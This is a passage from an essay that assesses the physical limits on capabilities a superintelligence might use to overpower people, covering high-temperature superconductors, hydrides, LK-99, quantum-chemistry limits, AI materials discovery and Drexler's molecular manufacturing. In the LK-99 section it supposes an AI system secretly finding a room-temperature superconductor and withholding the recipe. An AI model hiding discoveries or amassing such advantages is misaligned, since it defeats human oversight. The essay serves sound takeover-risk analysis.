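If the attraction is weak, the theory gives the critical temperature, below which the metal superconducts, as

T_c ≈ 1.13 θ e^(−1/λ)

Here θ is the energy of the fastest atomic vibrations, expressed as a temperature, and λ is the strength of the attraction. Because λ is in the exponent, a small error in it causes a larger error in the predicted critical temperature. For a metal with θ = 300 K, the formula gives 12 K if λ is 0.30 and 16 K if it is 0.33, so overestimating the attraction by a tenth raises the prediction by about a third.

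By the early 1970s the highest known superconducting temperature was 23 K, in an alloy of niobium and germanium, and that record stood for 13 years. Many physicists came to believe that no material would superconduct much above 30 K.

### The ceramics of 1986 and 1987

Bernd Matthias, who discovered hundreds of superconductors, is said to have advised colleagues to stay away from oxygen, magnetism, insulators and theorists. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, ignored most of this advice. From 1983 they searched among metal oxides, most of which barely conduct. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1987), they reasoned that the electrons of copper or nickel atoms in an oxide might interact unusually strongly with the surrounding crystal, as the BCS theory requires. Chemists in France had already made a suitable oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper,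 but had not tested it for superconductivity. In April 1986 Bednorz and Müller reported that it began to superconduct at about 35 K, 12 degrees above the previous record.

Ching-Wu Chu, at the University of Houston, found that squeezing the new material raised its critical temperature further. He and his colleagues tried to imitate the pressure by replacing lanthanum with yttrium, which has smaller atoms. The resulting compound, now known as YBCO, has a different structure from the one they expected and superconducts at 93 K. Liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant, boils at 77 K, so engineers no longer needed liquid helium to cool a superconductor. On 18 March 1987 physicists gave 51 talks on the new materials in one session in New York, which went on until early the next morning.

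In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-type oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987) describe the ideas that led them from niobium alloys to layered copper oxides. They reached the right materials, but probably for the wrong reason. If atomic vibrations bound the electron pairs in YBCO, replacing its oxygen with a heavier isotope should lower the critical temperature by several degrees, but the measured drop is less than one. Most physicists now think the pairing has more to do with the magnetism of the copper atoms, but they have no agreed theory of it. They also disagree about the pseudogap, a partial loss of available electron energies that appears in many of these compounds well above the critical temperature. It could be an early stage of pairing or a competing effect. McRae (2026), in *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors*, reports new evidence that it competes with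 pairing.

Physicists have no theory that derives the behaviour of YBCO from the known laws, so the belief that those laws permit it is an inference, though a strong one. In 1987 physicists in Birmingham measured the magnetic field trapped in a ring of YBCO and found that it changed in equal steps. The steps were the size that quantum mechanics predicts for particles with twice the charge of an electron, so the current consists of electron pairs, as in mercury. The energies involved are about a hundredth of an electronvolt. No experiment on these materials has conflicted with the basic equation, but it is difficult to solve for them.

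Some physicists would still call the rules that govern such a material new laws. Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, suggested that physicists could first invent a law and then build a material that obeys it. Peter Woit, in his blog post *Contemplating the End of Physics*, took this as a sign that research on fundamental laws had stalled. He expected AI to be good at finding laws of Dijkgraaf's kind, but doubted that they would be interesting enough to understand. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that designing systems to behave in a chosen way under given laws is engineering. Whether or not its rules count as new laws, anything a superintelligence built this way would have to obey the equation for electrons and nuclei.

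### Why the equation is not enough

titotal, the computational physicist who disputed Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple, has used ordinary salt to show what solving this equation would involve. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. A very coarse grid with ten points in each direction has 1,000 points. Electrons repel one another, so it is not enough to know how likely each electron is to be at each point. The wave function, which describes the whole system, needs a number for every possible arrangement of all 28 electrons. That is 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

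Electrons are identical, so most of these numbers are redundant, but removing the duplicates still leaves about 10⁶². This is a simple example of the many-body problem. A better computer barely helps, because each extra electron multiplies the storage needed by up to a thousand.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces the wave function with the density of electrons at each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density in principle determines the lowest energy exactly. But the formula for that energy includes a term nobody knows in full, so physicists have to guess it.

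The simplest approximation treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform gas, and its computing time grows as the cube of the number of electrons. GW, a more accurate method, models the interactions more closely, but its computing time grows as the fourth power. titotal supposes that a 128-core machine takes one minute to do the simpler calculation for 100 outer electrons, or about ten atoms of a typical oxide.

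| Outer electrons | Density functional theory, simplest version | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Programmers have found versions of both methods whose computing time grows less steeply, so the estimate of millennia is not a fixed limit. Accuracy is harder to improve. titotal's test case is the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron in a semiconductor, which determines the colour of an LED. The simplest method often gives half the true value or less. Even the full GW method is wrong by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

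Superconductivity is much harder to predict, because the energies that decide it are tiny. The magnetic field needed to destroy superconductivity in YBCO implies that pairing lowers the energy by only about 0.0002 eV for each copper atom in the conducting layers, while the electrons of a single copper atom have a total energy of about 45,000 eV. Most of the error in a calculation cancels when a theorist compares two states of the same material, but the remaining error has to be smaller than 0.0002 eV. In the 1980s the standard approximation even predicted that lanthanum copper oxide, the parent compound of Bednorz and Müller's ceramic, is a metal, when it is an insulator.

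Even an exact solution would not be enough to predict how a particular piece of material behaves. One foreign atom in a hundred million can make silicon conduct about ten thousand times better. YBCO superconducts with seven oxygen atoms for every three copper atoms, but with six it is an insulator. Predicting the result of a recipe requires knowing where every ingredient ends up, including accidental impurities.

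### Hydrogen compounds that theorists predicted

Theorists predict superconductivity much better when vibrating atoms bind the pairs and the electrons are otherwise fairly independent. In 1968 Neil Ashcroft pointed out that hydrogen, if squeezed until it became a metal, might superconduct at high temperatures. Hydrogen atoms are the lightest, so they vibrate fastest, which makes θ in the BCS formula large. Squeezing pure hydrogen hard enough is extremely difficult, so in 2004 Ashcroft proposed using hydrogen-rich compounds, in which the other atoms already compress the hydrogen somewhat.

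By then, computers could search for the crystal structures that a compound would adopt under pressure. The figures in *First-principles study on the high-Tc superconductivity of Mg-Ti-H ternary hydrides* (2026) and in a 2025 paper on the last compound in the table show that these calculations were successful. A gigapascal (GPa) is about ten thousand times atmospheric pressure.

| Compound | Prediction | Measurement |
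|---|---|---|
| Sulfur and hydrogen (H₃S) | 191–204 K at 200 GPa | 203 K at 155 GPa |
| Calcium and hydrogen (CaH₆) | 220–235 K at 150 GPa | 215 K at 172 GPa |
| Lanthanum and hydrogen (LaH₁₀) | 286–288 K at 200–210 GPa | 250–260 K at 170–190 GPa |
| Lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen (LaSc₂H₂₄) | 296 K at 250 GPa | up to 298 K at about 260 GPa |

The discovery of H₃S involved some luck. Mikhail Eremets's group in Mainz was squeezing ordinary hydrogen sulfide, H₂S, for which theorists had predicted superconductivity at about 80 K. Under pressure it broke down and formed H₃S, for which another group had recently predicted the higher figure.

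If confirmed, LaSc₂H₂₄ would be the first room-temperature superconductor. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, mixed lanthanum and scandium in the proportions their theory required, squeezed the alloy between two diamonds and heated it with a laser. About ten attempts between 200 and 250 GPa did not give the higher critical temperature they hoped for, so they raised the pressure to 260 GPa. The resistance fell to zero, and a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature, as expected in a superconductor. The samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across, too small to test for the Meissner effect, and X-rays could not show exactly where the hydrogen atoms were.

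Theorists are still predicting new superconductors, and experimenters are still testing those predictions. *Superconductivity of Tellurium Polyhydride with Tc above 90K* (2026) reports superconductivity at 91 K in a compound of tellurium and hydrogen. These materials are of little use to engineers because they fall apart when the pressure drops. Researchers now hope to find a hydride that survives at ordinary pressure. *Theoretical prediction of strong-coupling superconductivity in a hypothetical NaAlH3 phase* (2026) proposes one, but nobody has made it.

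### LK-99

In July 2023 researchers in South Korea announced that LK-99, a lead compound in which copper replaced some of the lead, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and temperatures up to 127 °C. They posted a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. The recipe needed only common chemicals and a furnace, so laboratories and amateurs around the world immediately tried it.

Sinéad Griffin, a theorist at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, calculated that the ideal compound would have an unusually narrow range of electron energies, a feature found in some superconductors. Many people online took this as confirmation of superconductivity, but her calculation relied on density functional theory, which is least reliable for strongly interacting electrons like these.

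Within about a month, experimenters had explained the results. The recipe also produces copper sulfide, whose resistance drops sharply at around 104 °C, the temperature where the Korean team had seen a sudden drop. Ordinary magnetism made the samples tilt and half float. A group at the Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart then grew sulfur-free crystals, which were insulators.

LK-99 is reassuring in one respect, because people could quickly check the claim by cooling a sample and measuring its resistance, without understanding the material. But they could do this only because the recipe was public. If an AI system found a real room-temperature superconductor and kept the recipe secret, nobody would have anything to check. The work would not be easy to detect either, since it may need little equipment. Bednorz and Müller broke the temperature record with small samples and an oven, whereas the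 Manhattan Project needed factories.

### Whether a better reasoner could solve the equation

One objection to titotal is that a superintelligence would find better approximations than people have. titotal replies that there is a mathematical limit on the accuracy anyone can achieve in a given time, and that no law of nature makes every useful calculation practical.

In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed that an efficient general method for finding the lowest energy of interacting electrons would also solve a class of problems that most experts believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. They also showed that nobody can expect to find an efficient way to compute the missing term in density functional theory for every case. These limits are mathematical, so more intelligence would not remove them.

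But these results are about the hardest cases. Schuch and Verstraete imagined a grid of electrons with a separately chosen magnetic field at every point, which can encode almost any puzzle, whereas real crystals repeat the same few atoms. A real material also has to reach its state by physical processes. Glass never reaches its arrangement of lowest energy, so nobody needs to calculate that arrangement to predict how a window will behave. The proofs rule out a method that works for everything, but a superintelligence that wanted a better superconductor would need only one that worked for a promising family of materials.

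Recent work gives some support to the optimists. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a neural network called Skala to supply the missing term in density functional theory. Skala predicts the energy needed to pull small molecules apart with an error of around 0.04 eV, which is accurate enough for much of chemistry, and it takes little more computing time than the standard approximations. titotal had written that machine learning in this field was mostly limited by the accuracy of the approximations it learned from. Skala avoided this limit by learning from slower and more accurate calculations. Those calculations are practical only for small molecules, because the computing time of the usual method grows as the seventh power of the size. There are no such data for copper oxides, and an error of 0.04 eV is 200 times the energy that pairing saves per copper atom in YBCO.

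Another approach, which needs no data, uses a neural network to represent the wave function itself. The network takes the positions of all the electrons as input and outputs a single number. By a theorem of quantum mechanics, no trial wave function has an average energy below the true lowest energy. A computer can therefore adjust the network to lower the energy, and each reduction brings it closer to the true value. In 2020 DeepMind's FermiNet did this for molecules with up to 30 electrons, two more than in titotal's example, using under a million adjustable numbers instead of 10⁶². This is possible because the wave functions of real molecules are far from arbitrary.

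In 2025 Liang Fu, a physicist at MIT, and his colleagues applied such a network to a model of electrons that attract one another. The network arrived at a superconducting state, although they had not built in the assumption that electrons form pairs. They had built in the attraction, however, and nobody can derive where it comes from in copper oxides. The Hubbard model, a simplified model of those materials, includes only the hopping of electrons between points on a square grid and an increase in energy when two land on the same point. Physicists have argued for decades about when it superconducts, because the competing states have nearly the same energy.

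titotal thinks quantum computers might do better, and there is a good argument for this. A quantum computer can follow how a group of electrons changes over time with an effort that grows only moderately with their number, because it stores a quantum state directly. An agent with a large one could imitate a material instead of solving for it. It would still have to build the machine first, and then decide which materials to imitate.

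Perfect prediction may be unnecessary. An agent that could make and test samples would need only a method that narrows millions of candidates to a few hundred. The discovery of magnesium diboride suggests that people have missed some superconductors that were easy to find. Chemists had known the compound since the 1950s, but no one reported testing it for superconductivity until 2001, when a Japanese group found that it superconducts at up to 39 K. Theorists soon explained this with an extended version of the BCS theory. A patient reasoner with the computers of the 1990s could probably have predicted it without a laboratory.

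### What AI has found so far

AI systems can already propose materials far faster than anyone can make them. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, and released the 380,000 predicted to be the most stable. The same month, a team in Berkeley described the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders and software interprets the results. The team claimed that the lab had made dozens of new compounds.

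Chemists disputed both claims. *Generating is not discovering* (Inácio, 2026), a preprint from a Brazilian company, summarises the criticism. One group concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials and that about two thirds of its 43 compounds were probably already known. The software had predicted crystals in which different metals occupy separate, regular positions, while the robots had probably made familiar versions in which the metals are mixed at random. *Nature* published a correction to the A-Lab paper in January 2026. Two other chemists found "scant evidence" that GNoME's compounds were at once new, credible and useful.

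Inácio also tested MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystal structures on request. None of its 1,248 structures was both new and stable and also had a structural feature that he associates with pairing. He is the sole author and set the criteria himself. A more basic weakness is that the test looks for features of superconductors that people already understand, so a chemist screening candidates this way in 1985 would have rejected the copper oxides.

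AI has had some success with ordinary superconductors. *Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery* (2025) describes how a neural network helped cut 1.3 million candidates to 741 stable compounds with calculated critical temperatures above 5 K. The researchers then made two of these compounds and confirmed that they superconduct. The screening's 87 per cent precision was measured against a slower calculation, not experiments.

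In December 2025 a team led from Aalto University in Finland reported two more superconductors, YRu₃B₂ and LuRu₃B₂, whose ruthenium atoms are arranged like a woven basket. According to Aalto University's *How to search for a material that does not yet exist*, the team's algorithm can analyse hundreds of millions of compounds and has produced thousands of candidates, of which the team has made two. Both superconduct only below about 1 K, and ECOticias reports that the team had predicted higher temperatures. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026) presents ElementsClaw, an AI agent that recommends compounds for chemists to make. It predicted that molybdenum nitride would superconduct below 17.5 K, and the measured value is 12.1 K. Errors of this size are tolerable in a first screening of candidates.

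These systems learn mainly from known superconductors or from calculations based on the BCS theory, so they tend to find similar materials. The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude* that human science favours patterns simple enough to write as a formula, and that materials may also follow useful patterns too complicated for anyone to hold in mind. An AI might use such a pattern to choose materials without being able to explain it to us. This is plausible, since neural networks already predict how proteins fold without giving a simple rule. But a system needs examples to learn a pattern, and there are few known families of superconductors that do not fit the BCS theory, none of which were copper oxides before 1986.

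The latest record at ordinary pressure, 151 K, was set without AI. A copper oxide containing mercury had held the previous record of 133 K since 1993, and under pressure it superconducts at up to 164 K. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) describes squeezing crystals of it to about 19 GPa, cooling them to 4.2 K and quickly releasing the pressure, after which the material kept part of the improvement. The improvement is fragile, however, and warming one sample to room temperature lowered its critical temperature from 147 to 143 K. Another sample showed a sign of superconductivity at 172 K, which the team could not reproduce.

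### What an unforeseen material could do

Chu, who also led this work, says in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Smash Superconductivity Record at Normal Pressure* that power grids lose about 8 per cent of their electricity in transmission. A cheap superconductor that worked at room temperature could save most of that. It would also make strong magnets cheaper. In a fusion reactor, the power from a given volume of fuel rises roughly as the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field can make a reactor of the same output about sixteen times smaller in volume. The first agent to have such a material could gain a real advantage in energy, transport and perhaps computing.

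The advantage might take a long time to arrive. Inácio gives the price of YBCO tape for fusion magnets as about 300 dollars for each metre that carries a thousand amperes, against a target of around 10 dollars. Nearly forty years after the discovery, manufacturers still struggle to grow kilometres of tape with all the crystals aligned, which they must do because the current collapses wherever two misaligned crystals meet. A superintelligence would probably solve this faster than people have, but it would need factories to do so.

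Known constants limit what any material can do. The charge and mass of the electron fix the strength of chemical bonds at a few electronvolts, which caps the chemical energy a substance can store. Hydrogen atoms joining into molecules release about 220 million joules per kilogram, near the maximum for chemistry. That is about fifty times as much as TNT releases, but hundreds of thousands of times less than the fission of uranium-235. A superconducting coil stores energy in its magnetic field, but the field pushes the coil apart, so the strength of the coil's materials limits how much it can hold. A coil supported by strong steel can store about a thirtieth as much energy as the same mass of TNT.

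The critical temperature is harder to limit. Kostya Trachenko, a physicist in London, and his colleagues have estimated the fastest possible vibration of atoms in a solid from the fundamental constants. The energy is roughly

13.6 eV × √(mₑ/mₚ) ≈ 0.32 eV

where 13.6 eV is the energy that binds the electron in a hydrogen atom, and mₑ and mₚ are the masses of the electron and the proton. As a temperature, this is about 3,700 K. Superconductivity that depends on vibrations has to stop well below that, and they put the limit somewhere between a hundred and a thousand kelvin. Room temperature is comfortably inside this range, so the constants do not rule out a room-temperature superconductor.

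A more detailed study in 2025 by Miguel Marques and his colleagues is less encouraging. They analysed calculations for more than 20,000 metals and found that compounds with faster vibrations tended to have a weaker attraction between electrons, and that those with the highest predicted superconducting temperatures were usually the least stable. They concluded that a room-temperature superconductor of the BCS kind is extremely unlikely at ordinary pressure. This estimate is based on the materials they examined and does not cover copper oxides or materials that superconduct in a way nobody has thought of. Theorists have also proposed limits on the superconducting temperature based on the density and energy of the electrons. In 2022 Johannes Hofmann, Debanjan Chowdhury and others constructed theoretical models that exceed each of the main limits, so none is a true bound, though they accept that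 the limits are useful for many real materials.

Energy is also a poor guide to the effects of a material that spreads. In 1969 some chemists believed that water could turn into a thick, stable form called polywater, and one scientist warned in *Nature* that it might convert the oceans if it escaped. Others replied that water had been in contact with every kind of rock for billions of years without this happening. Polywater turned out to be ordinary water contaminated with substances such as dissolved glass and sweat.

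The natural record offers no such protection against substances that did not exist before people made them. The HIV drug ritonavir went on sale in 1996 in capsules that held it in solution. In 1998 some capsules began to fail quality tests because the molecule had started to form a second, more stable crystal that hardly dissolved. Traces of the new crystal were enough to make more of it form. It soon appeared at other sites, and the manufacturer could then no longer reliably make the original form. The company had to withdraw the capsules and reformulate the drug.

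## Molecular machines: a proposed capability that needs no new law

Chemists make copper-oxide superconductors by mixing powders and heating them, without placing each atom individually. In the 1980s the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed that machines far smaller than a living cell could put atoms exactly where a designer wanted them. He later called this molecular manufacturing. Writers on AI risk mention it more often than any other technology when they explain how a superintelligence might overpower people. The proposal assumes no unknown physical law, so the doubts about it concern chemistry and engineering.

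### Drexler's proposal

In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid or a gas, and chemists influence the result by choosing the ingredients and the temperature. One of Drexler's machines would instead hold a reactive molecule at the tip of an arm and press it against a chosen spot, a method called mechanosynthesis. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents letters between Drexler and his best-known critic, along with Drexler's design for a tool that deposits carbon. The tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond and presses it against the object being built, where the atom forms new bonds. The tool then turns 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond, and pulls away, which breaks the other half.

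Heat makes the arm tremble, so the tip might reach the wrong atom. For an arm of stiffness k at absolute temperature T, the typical error in position is

σ = √(k_B T / k)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the error at room temperature is about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the tip would end up closer to the wrong atom about once in 6,000 tries. An arm four times as stiff would miss less than once in ten trillion tries. Trembling therefore does not rule the idea out, provided the arm is stiff enough.

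Even if a single arm placed a billion atoms a second, it would need about 48 million years to make 30 grams of diamond. Drexler therefore imagined desktop factories with vast numbers of arms working side by side, computers to control them and conveyors to carry parts. The smallest devices would join molecules into small parts, and bigger devices would join those into larger ones. Such a factory could also build more factories. Drexler argues that a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often, so the factory would be very productive for its weight.

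### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize in 1996, argued in a 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, that these machines were impossible. A chemical reaction typically involves five to fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre across, and Smalley thought a machine would need a separate finger to control each one. He thought the fingers, which are also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky to release the atoms they carried, because those atoms would bond to them.

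Drexler answered that his machines need no such fingers, because the atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, position whole molecules without fingers. Smalley accepted that a tool like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes work only in water, he wrote, and a machine that needed water could not make steel, copper or silicon crystals. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he argued, they would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded people for centuries.

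Drexler replied that groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could do much of what water does. A machine that holds two molecules in the right orientation also makes them collide correctly more than a trillion times a second. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusion, but that none would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

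Smalley's claim was wrong even about enzymes, since Alexander Klibanov, a chemist at MIT, showed in the 1980s that many of them work in organic solvents with hardly any water. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee, then at Cornell University, used the tip of a microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule in a vacuum and bond it to an iron atom.

Smalley's other objection has held up better. He wrote that when a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way the designer wants, because the intended reaction requires many atoms to move in coordination. Drexler had said that a designer could then choose other conditions or another product. Smalley expected the combinations that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list", but the basic laws do not show how long that list is.

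According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, Smalley's fingers objection applies to mechanosynthesis and has no bearing on machine self-replication, which living cells show is possible.

### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares cite cells as proof that molecular machines are possible. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second, and another that turns like a water wheel when protons flow through it. Ribosomes follow genetic instructions to link amino acids in a given order, so they can make an enormous variety of proteins. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and many strains double their numbers in ten to twenty hours.

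So the known laws allow tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight, and tiny machines that build to order. This doesn't settle whether they also allow stiff, dry machines that build diamond, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that what nature has built is only a lower limit on what is possible. The forces that fold proteins are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Evolution favours soft material because small mutations can then produce a slightly different protein that still works.

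Evolution also has to work in small steps, each of them useful. In giraffes, a nerve from the brain to the throat runs down the neck and back up, about fifteen feet, because it took a direct route in their fishlike ancestors and evolution never rerouted it. An arm that places atoms would be useless until complete, so evolution would be unlikely to produce one even if engineers could build it easily. Its absence from nature is therefore only weak evidence that it can't be built.

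Biology may still be a poor guide to Drexler's machines. In *For FAI*, a LessWrong discussion started by a materials scientist, one commenter pointed out that life builds from a few dozen standard units and tolerates mistakes. About a tenth of large proteins contain a wrong amino acid, and cells spend a lot of energy maintaining themselves. A machine that relied on every atom being in place could not work like this. Another commenter replied that jets far outperform birds, and the first commenter answered that jets depend on concentrated fuel and heavy industry, which birds never had.

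The history of flight supports both sides. Birds showed that flight was possible, and engineers eventually surpassed them. But people had watched birds for thousands of years without learning how to build an aeroplane, and in 1901 the Wright brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel because the published figures had misled them.

### Placing atoms and designing proteins

Physicists have been able to move single atoms since 1989, when Don Eigler at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name. Xenon binds only weakly to a surface, so he did not have to break any strong bonds. In 2003 a group in Osaka used only mechanical force to pull a silicon atom out of a crystal surface and put another back, which is much closer to what Drexler had in mind. In 2016 physicists in Delft stored about 8,000 bits by moving gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms.

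A remaining difficulty is that experimenters rarely know the arrangement of atoms at the end of their probe. In 2025 researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported using specially designed molecules on a silicon surface to make an image of the probe's tip. The same molecules then repeatedly pulled single hydrogen atoms off the tip. This is mechanosynthesis, though removing hydrogen is only one of the many operations a factory would need.

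Another approach is to build machines that work in liquid. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a track and joins three amino acids in the order they sit on it. Each link takes hours, whereas a bacterial ribosome adds around fifteen amino acids a second.

Protein design has progressed much faster. In 2003 David Baker's group in Seattle designed a protein with a shape that nobody had seen in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this line of work. His group has since designed proteins that assemble into a ring around an axle, although nothing yet drives the ring in one direction.

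In 2025 a team led from the Weizmann Institute in Israel used computers to design enzymes for a reaction that no natural enzyme is known to have evolved to catalyze. The best worked about as well as typical natural enzymes do on their own reactions, without the rounds of laboratory improvement that earlier designs had needed. But only a few of the several dozen designs the team made had any measurable effect. BindCraft, a program for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, also came out in 2025. Depending on the target, between 10% and 100% of its designs worked in tests. Both results concern proteins, for which scientists have far more data than for any other kind of molecular machine.

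### Whether simulation could replace experiment

The argument for designing such machines by thought alone is that physicists know the equation for electrons and nuclei, so a computer that solved it could predict what any arrangement of atoms would do. A designer with these predictions would not need to build anything to test it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a milder version of this view, since they still expect a short period of testing.

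Some properties of a machine are easy to calculate even if nobody can build it. In 1998 Freitas worked out how an artificial red blood cell might perform if it were a diamond sphere a thousandth of a millimetre wide. He estimated that the sphere could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, so his design filled it to only 1,000. It would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of real cells. These estimates are much easier than working out how to make the sphere, because the strength of a diamond shell depends on well-known bonds and a hundredfold safety margin allows for large errors.

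Sceptics reply that the many-body problem forces computers to use approximations, and people usually trust an approximation only after comparing it with measurements of similar structures. Nobody has measured anything like a diamond machine arm. The sceptics say that if two approximations disagree about such an arm, more thought will not show which is right.

This goes too far, because a single reaction at the tip of an arm involves only a few dozen atoms, few enough that a designer can check fast calculations against slow but very accurate ones. The standard versions of density functional theory, for example, largely miss the weak attraction between nearby, unbonded molecules. That attraction is important for small parts that slide past each other, so this was a good reason to distrust such calculations. Chemists now add a simple correction that they derived largely from more accurate calculations,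 with little need for new experiments.

How accurate a prediction has to be also depends on the design. If the wanted reaction has an energy barrier lower than its nearest rival's by ΔE, then it happens more often by a factor of roughly

e^(ΔE / k_B T)

At room temperature, k_B T is about 0.026 eV, so an energy difference of 1 eV makes the wanted reaction about 6 × 10¹⁶ times more common than the wrong one. If the calculated difference is off by 0.3 eV, the ratio is still at least 6 × 10¹¹. But if the calculated difference is only 0.2 eV, the same error could mean that the wrong reaction is actually more common. A designer can therefore tolerate crude calculations by using only reactions with large energy differences.

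Whether Smalley's list is really short then depends on how many useful reactions have wide margins. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published calculations for nine tools that could, in theory, build diamond and make copies of themselves. They checked hundreds of possible side reactions. Their work suggests that the list is long enough to be interesting, but it relied on density functional theory, which is approximate, and nobody has built the full set of tools.

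The sceptics have a stronger case about facts that do not follow from the laws of physics. Calculation cannot reveal which atoms are at the end of a particular probe or where the impurities are in a particular crystal. An AI would have to measure these, have someone else measure them, or choose a process for which they do not matter. People have to make the first generation of tools with existing equipment, so this problem is worst at the start.

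Testing also becomes more valuable as a design gains parts. If a machine has 100 new parts, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of working as predicted, the whole machine will work the first time about once in 38,000 attempts. But if the designer makes ten versions of every part and tests them separately, the chance that all ten versions of a given part fail is one in ten billion. Those thousand small tests would help far more than even an enormous amount of extra thought about the complete machine. This argument fails if all ten versions depend on the same mistaken calculation, since they would then fail together.

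Running more tests at once does not help if each generation of tools has to build the next. Drexler expects such a sequence, starting with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid into machines with limited control, which people then use to build better ones. If there were five generations, each needing ten two-week rounds of testing, the laboratory work would take almost two years. With robots that finished a round in a day, it would take fifty days. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the length of a round probably matters more than how fast the designer thinks.

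Optimists often reply that better methods could overcome the difficulties that present ones face. Their favourite example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Simulating how a protein folds is usually far too slow, so AlphaFold recognises patterns instead. But it learned those patterns from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over half a century, and no such collection exists for diamond tools.

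The reply is a good reason not to treat today's difficulties as a limit. It doesn't show that any particular machine would work, because someone could use it to defend any feat. A defender of a particular machine has to say which better method would overcome the difficulty and where its data would come from.

### Growth on sunlight

People can limit some things about these machines without settling this dispute, because any machine that makes copies of itself needs energy. If it runs on sunlight, the mass it can add to each square metre is

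growth = S η / E

where S is the average sunlight, η is the fraction that the machine turns into useful work, and E is the energy it needs to build a kilogram of itself. Averaged over day and night, a fairly sunny place receives about 200 watts per square metre. At 10 per cent efficiency, a machine collects 1.7 million joules per square metre a day. If it needs 20 million joules (MJ) per kilogram, it grows by about 86 grams per square metre a day.

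*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) says land plants fix an average of 0.426 kilograms of carbon per square metre a year, which is about 2.6 grams of dry plant matter per square metre a day. The machine would grow more than thirty times as fast as that, but less than twice as fast as maize at its summer peak, which can add about 50 grams per square metre a day.

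| Assumptions | Sunlight (W/m²) | Efficiency | Energy per kilogram | Growth per m² per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 10% | 20 MJ | 86 g |
| Diamond made from carbon dioxide | 200 | 10% | 33 MJ | 52 g |
| Wasteful chemistry | 200 | 10% | 100 MJ | 17 g |
| Diamond with good solar cells | 200 | 30% | 33 MJ | 157 g |
| Diamond with perfect collectors in the sunniest deserts | 300 | 100% | 33 MJ | 785 g |

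Only the last row is a bound. The others are estimates, since a better design might be more efficient. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 MJ per kilogram by any method, because burning the diamond would release that much. So no solar-powered machine can add more than about 0.8 kilograms of diamond a day to each square metre. The bound does not apply to a machine made of materials similar to rock, which could in principle take much less energy to make.

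The bound does not stop a small population from growing very fast. A layer a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs about two grams per square metre, so at 86 grams a day it could double in about half an hour, and a thinner layer could double sooner. But once the layer covers the ground, extra machines only shade the others, and growth becomes steady instead of exponential. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a strain of algae that doubles in just over two hours, but a pond of it can't keep doubling after the water has turned green, for the same reason.

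Growth could also stop for lack of carbon. The air above each square metre holds only about 1.8 kilograms of it, so machines that covered the whole planet and grew by 86 grams per square metre a day would use it up in about three weeks. Freitas and Merkle also point out that real machines would wear out or suffer damage after some number of copies.

Freitas applied the same reasoning to machines made from common rock. He assumed 400 watts of sunlight per square metre for eight hours a day, 30 per cent efficiency and 100 MJ to build each kilogram. Even if the machines covered all the land from the first day, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things, forming a layer about a centimetre thick.

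### Heat

A machine could get around the sunlight limit by consuming something that stores energy, such as plants. Freitas estimates that the living matter on an average square metre of land would yield about 100 MJ, which the machine in the starting case would take two months to collect from sunlight. Using this energy quickly would produce a lot of heat, which leaves the Earth slowly.

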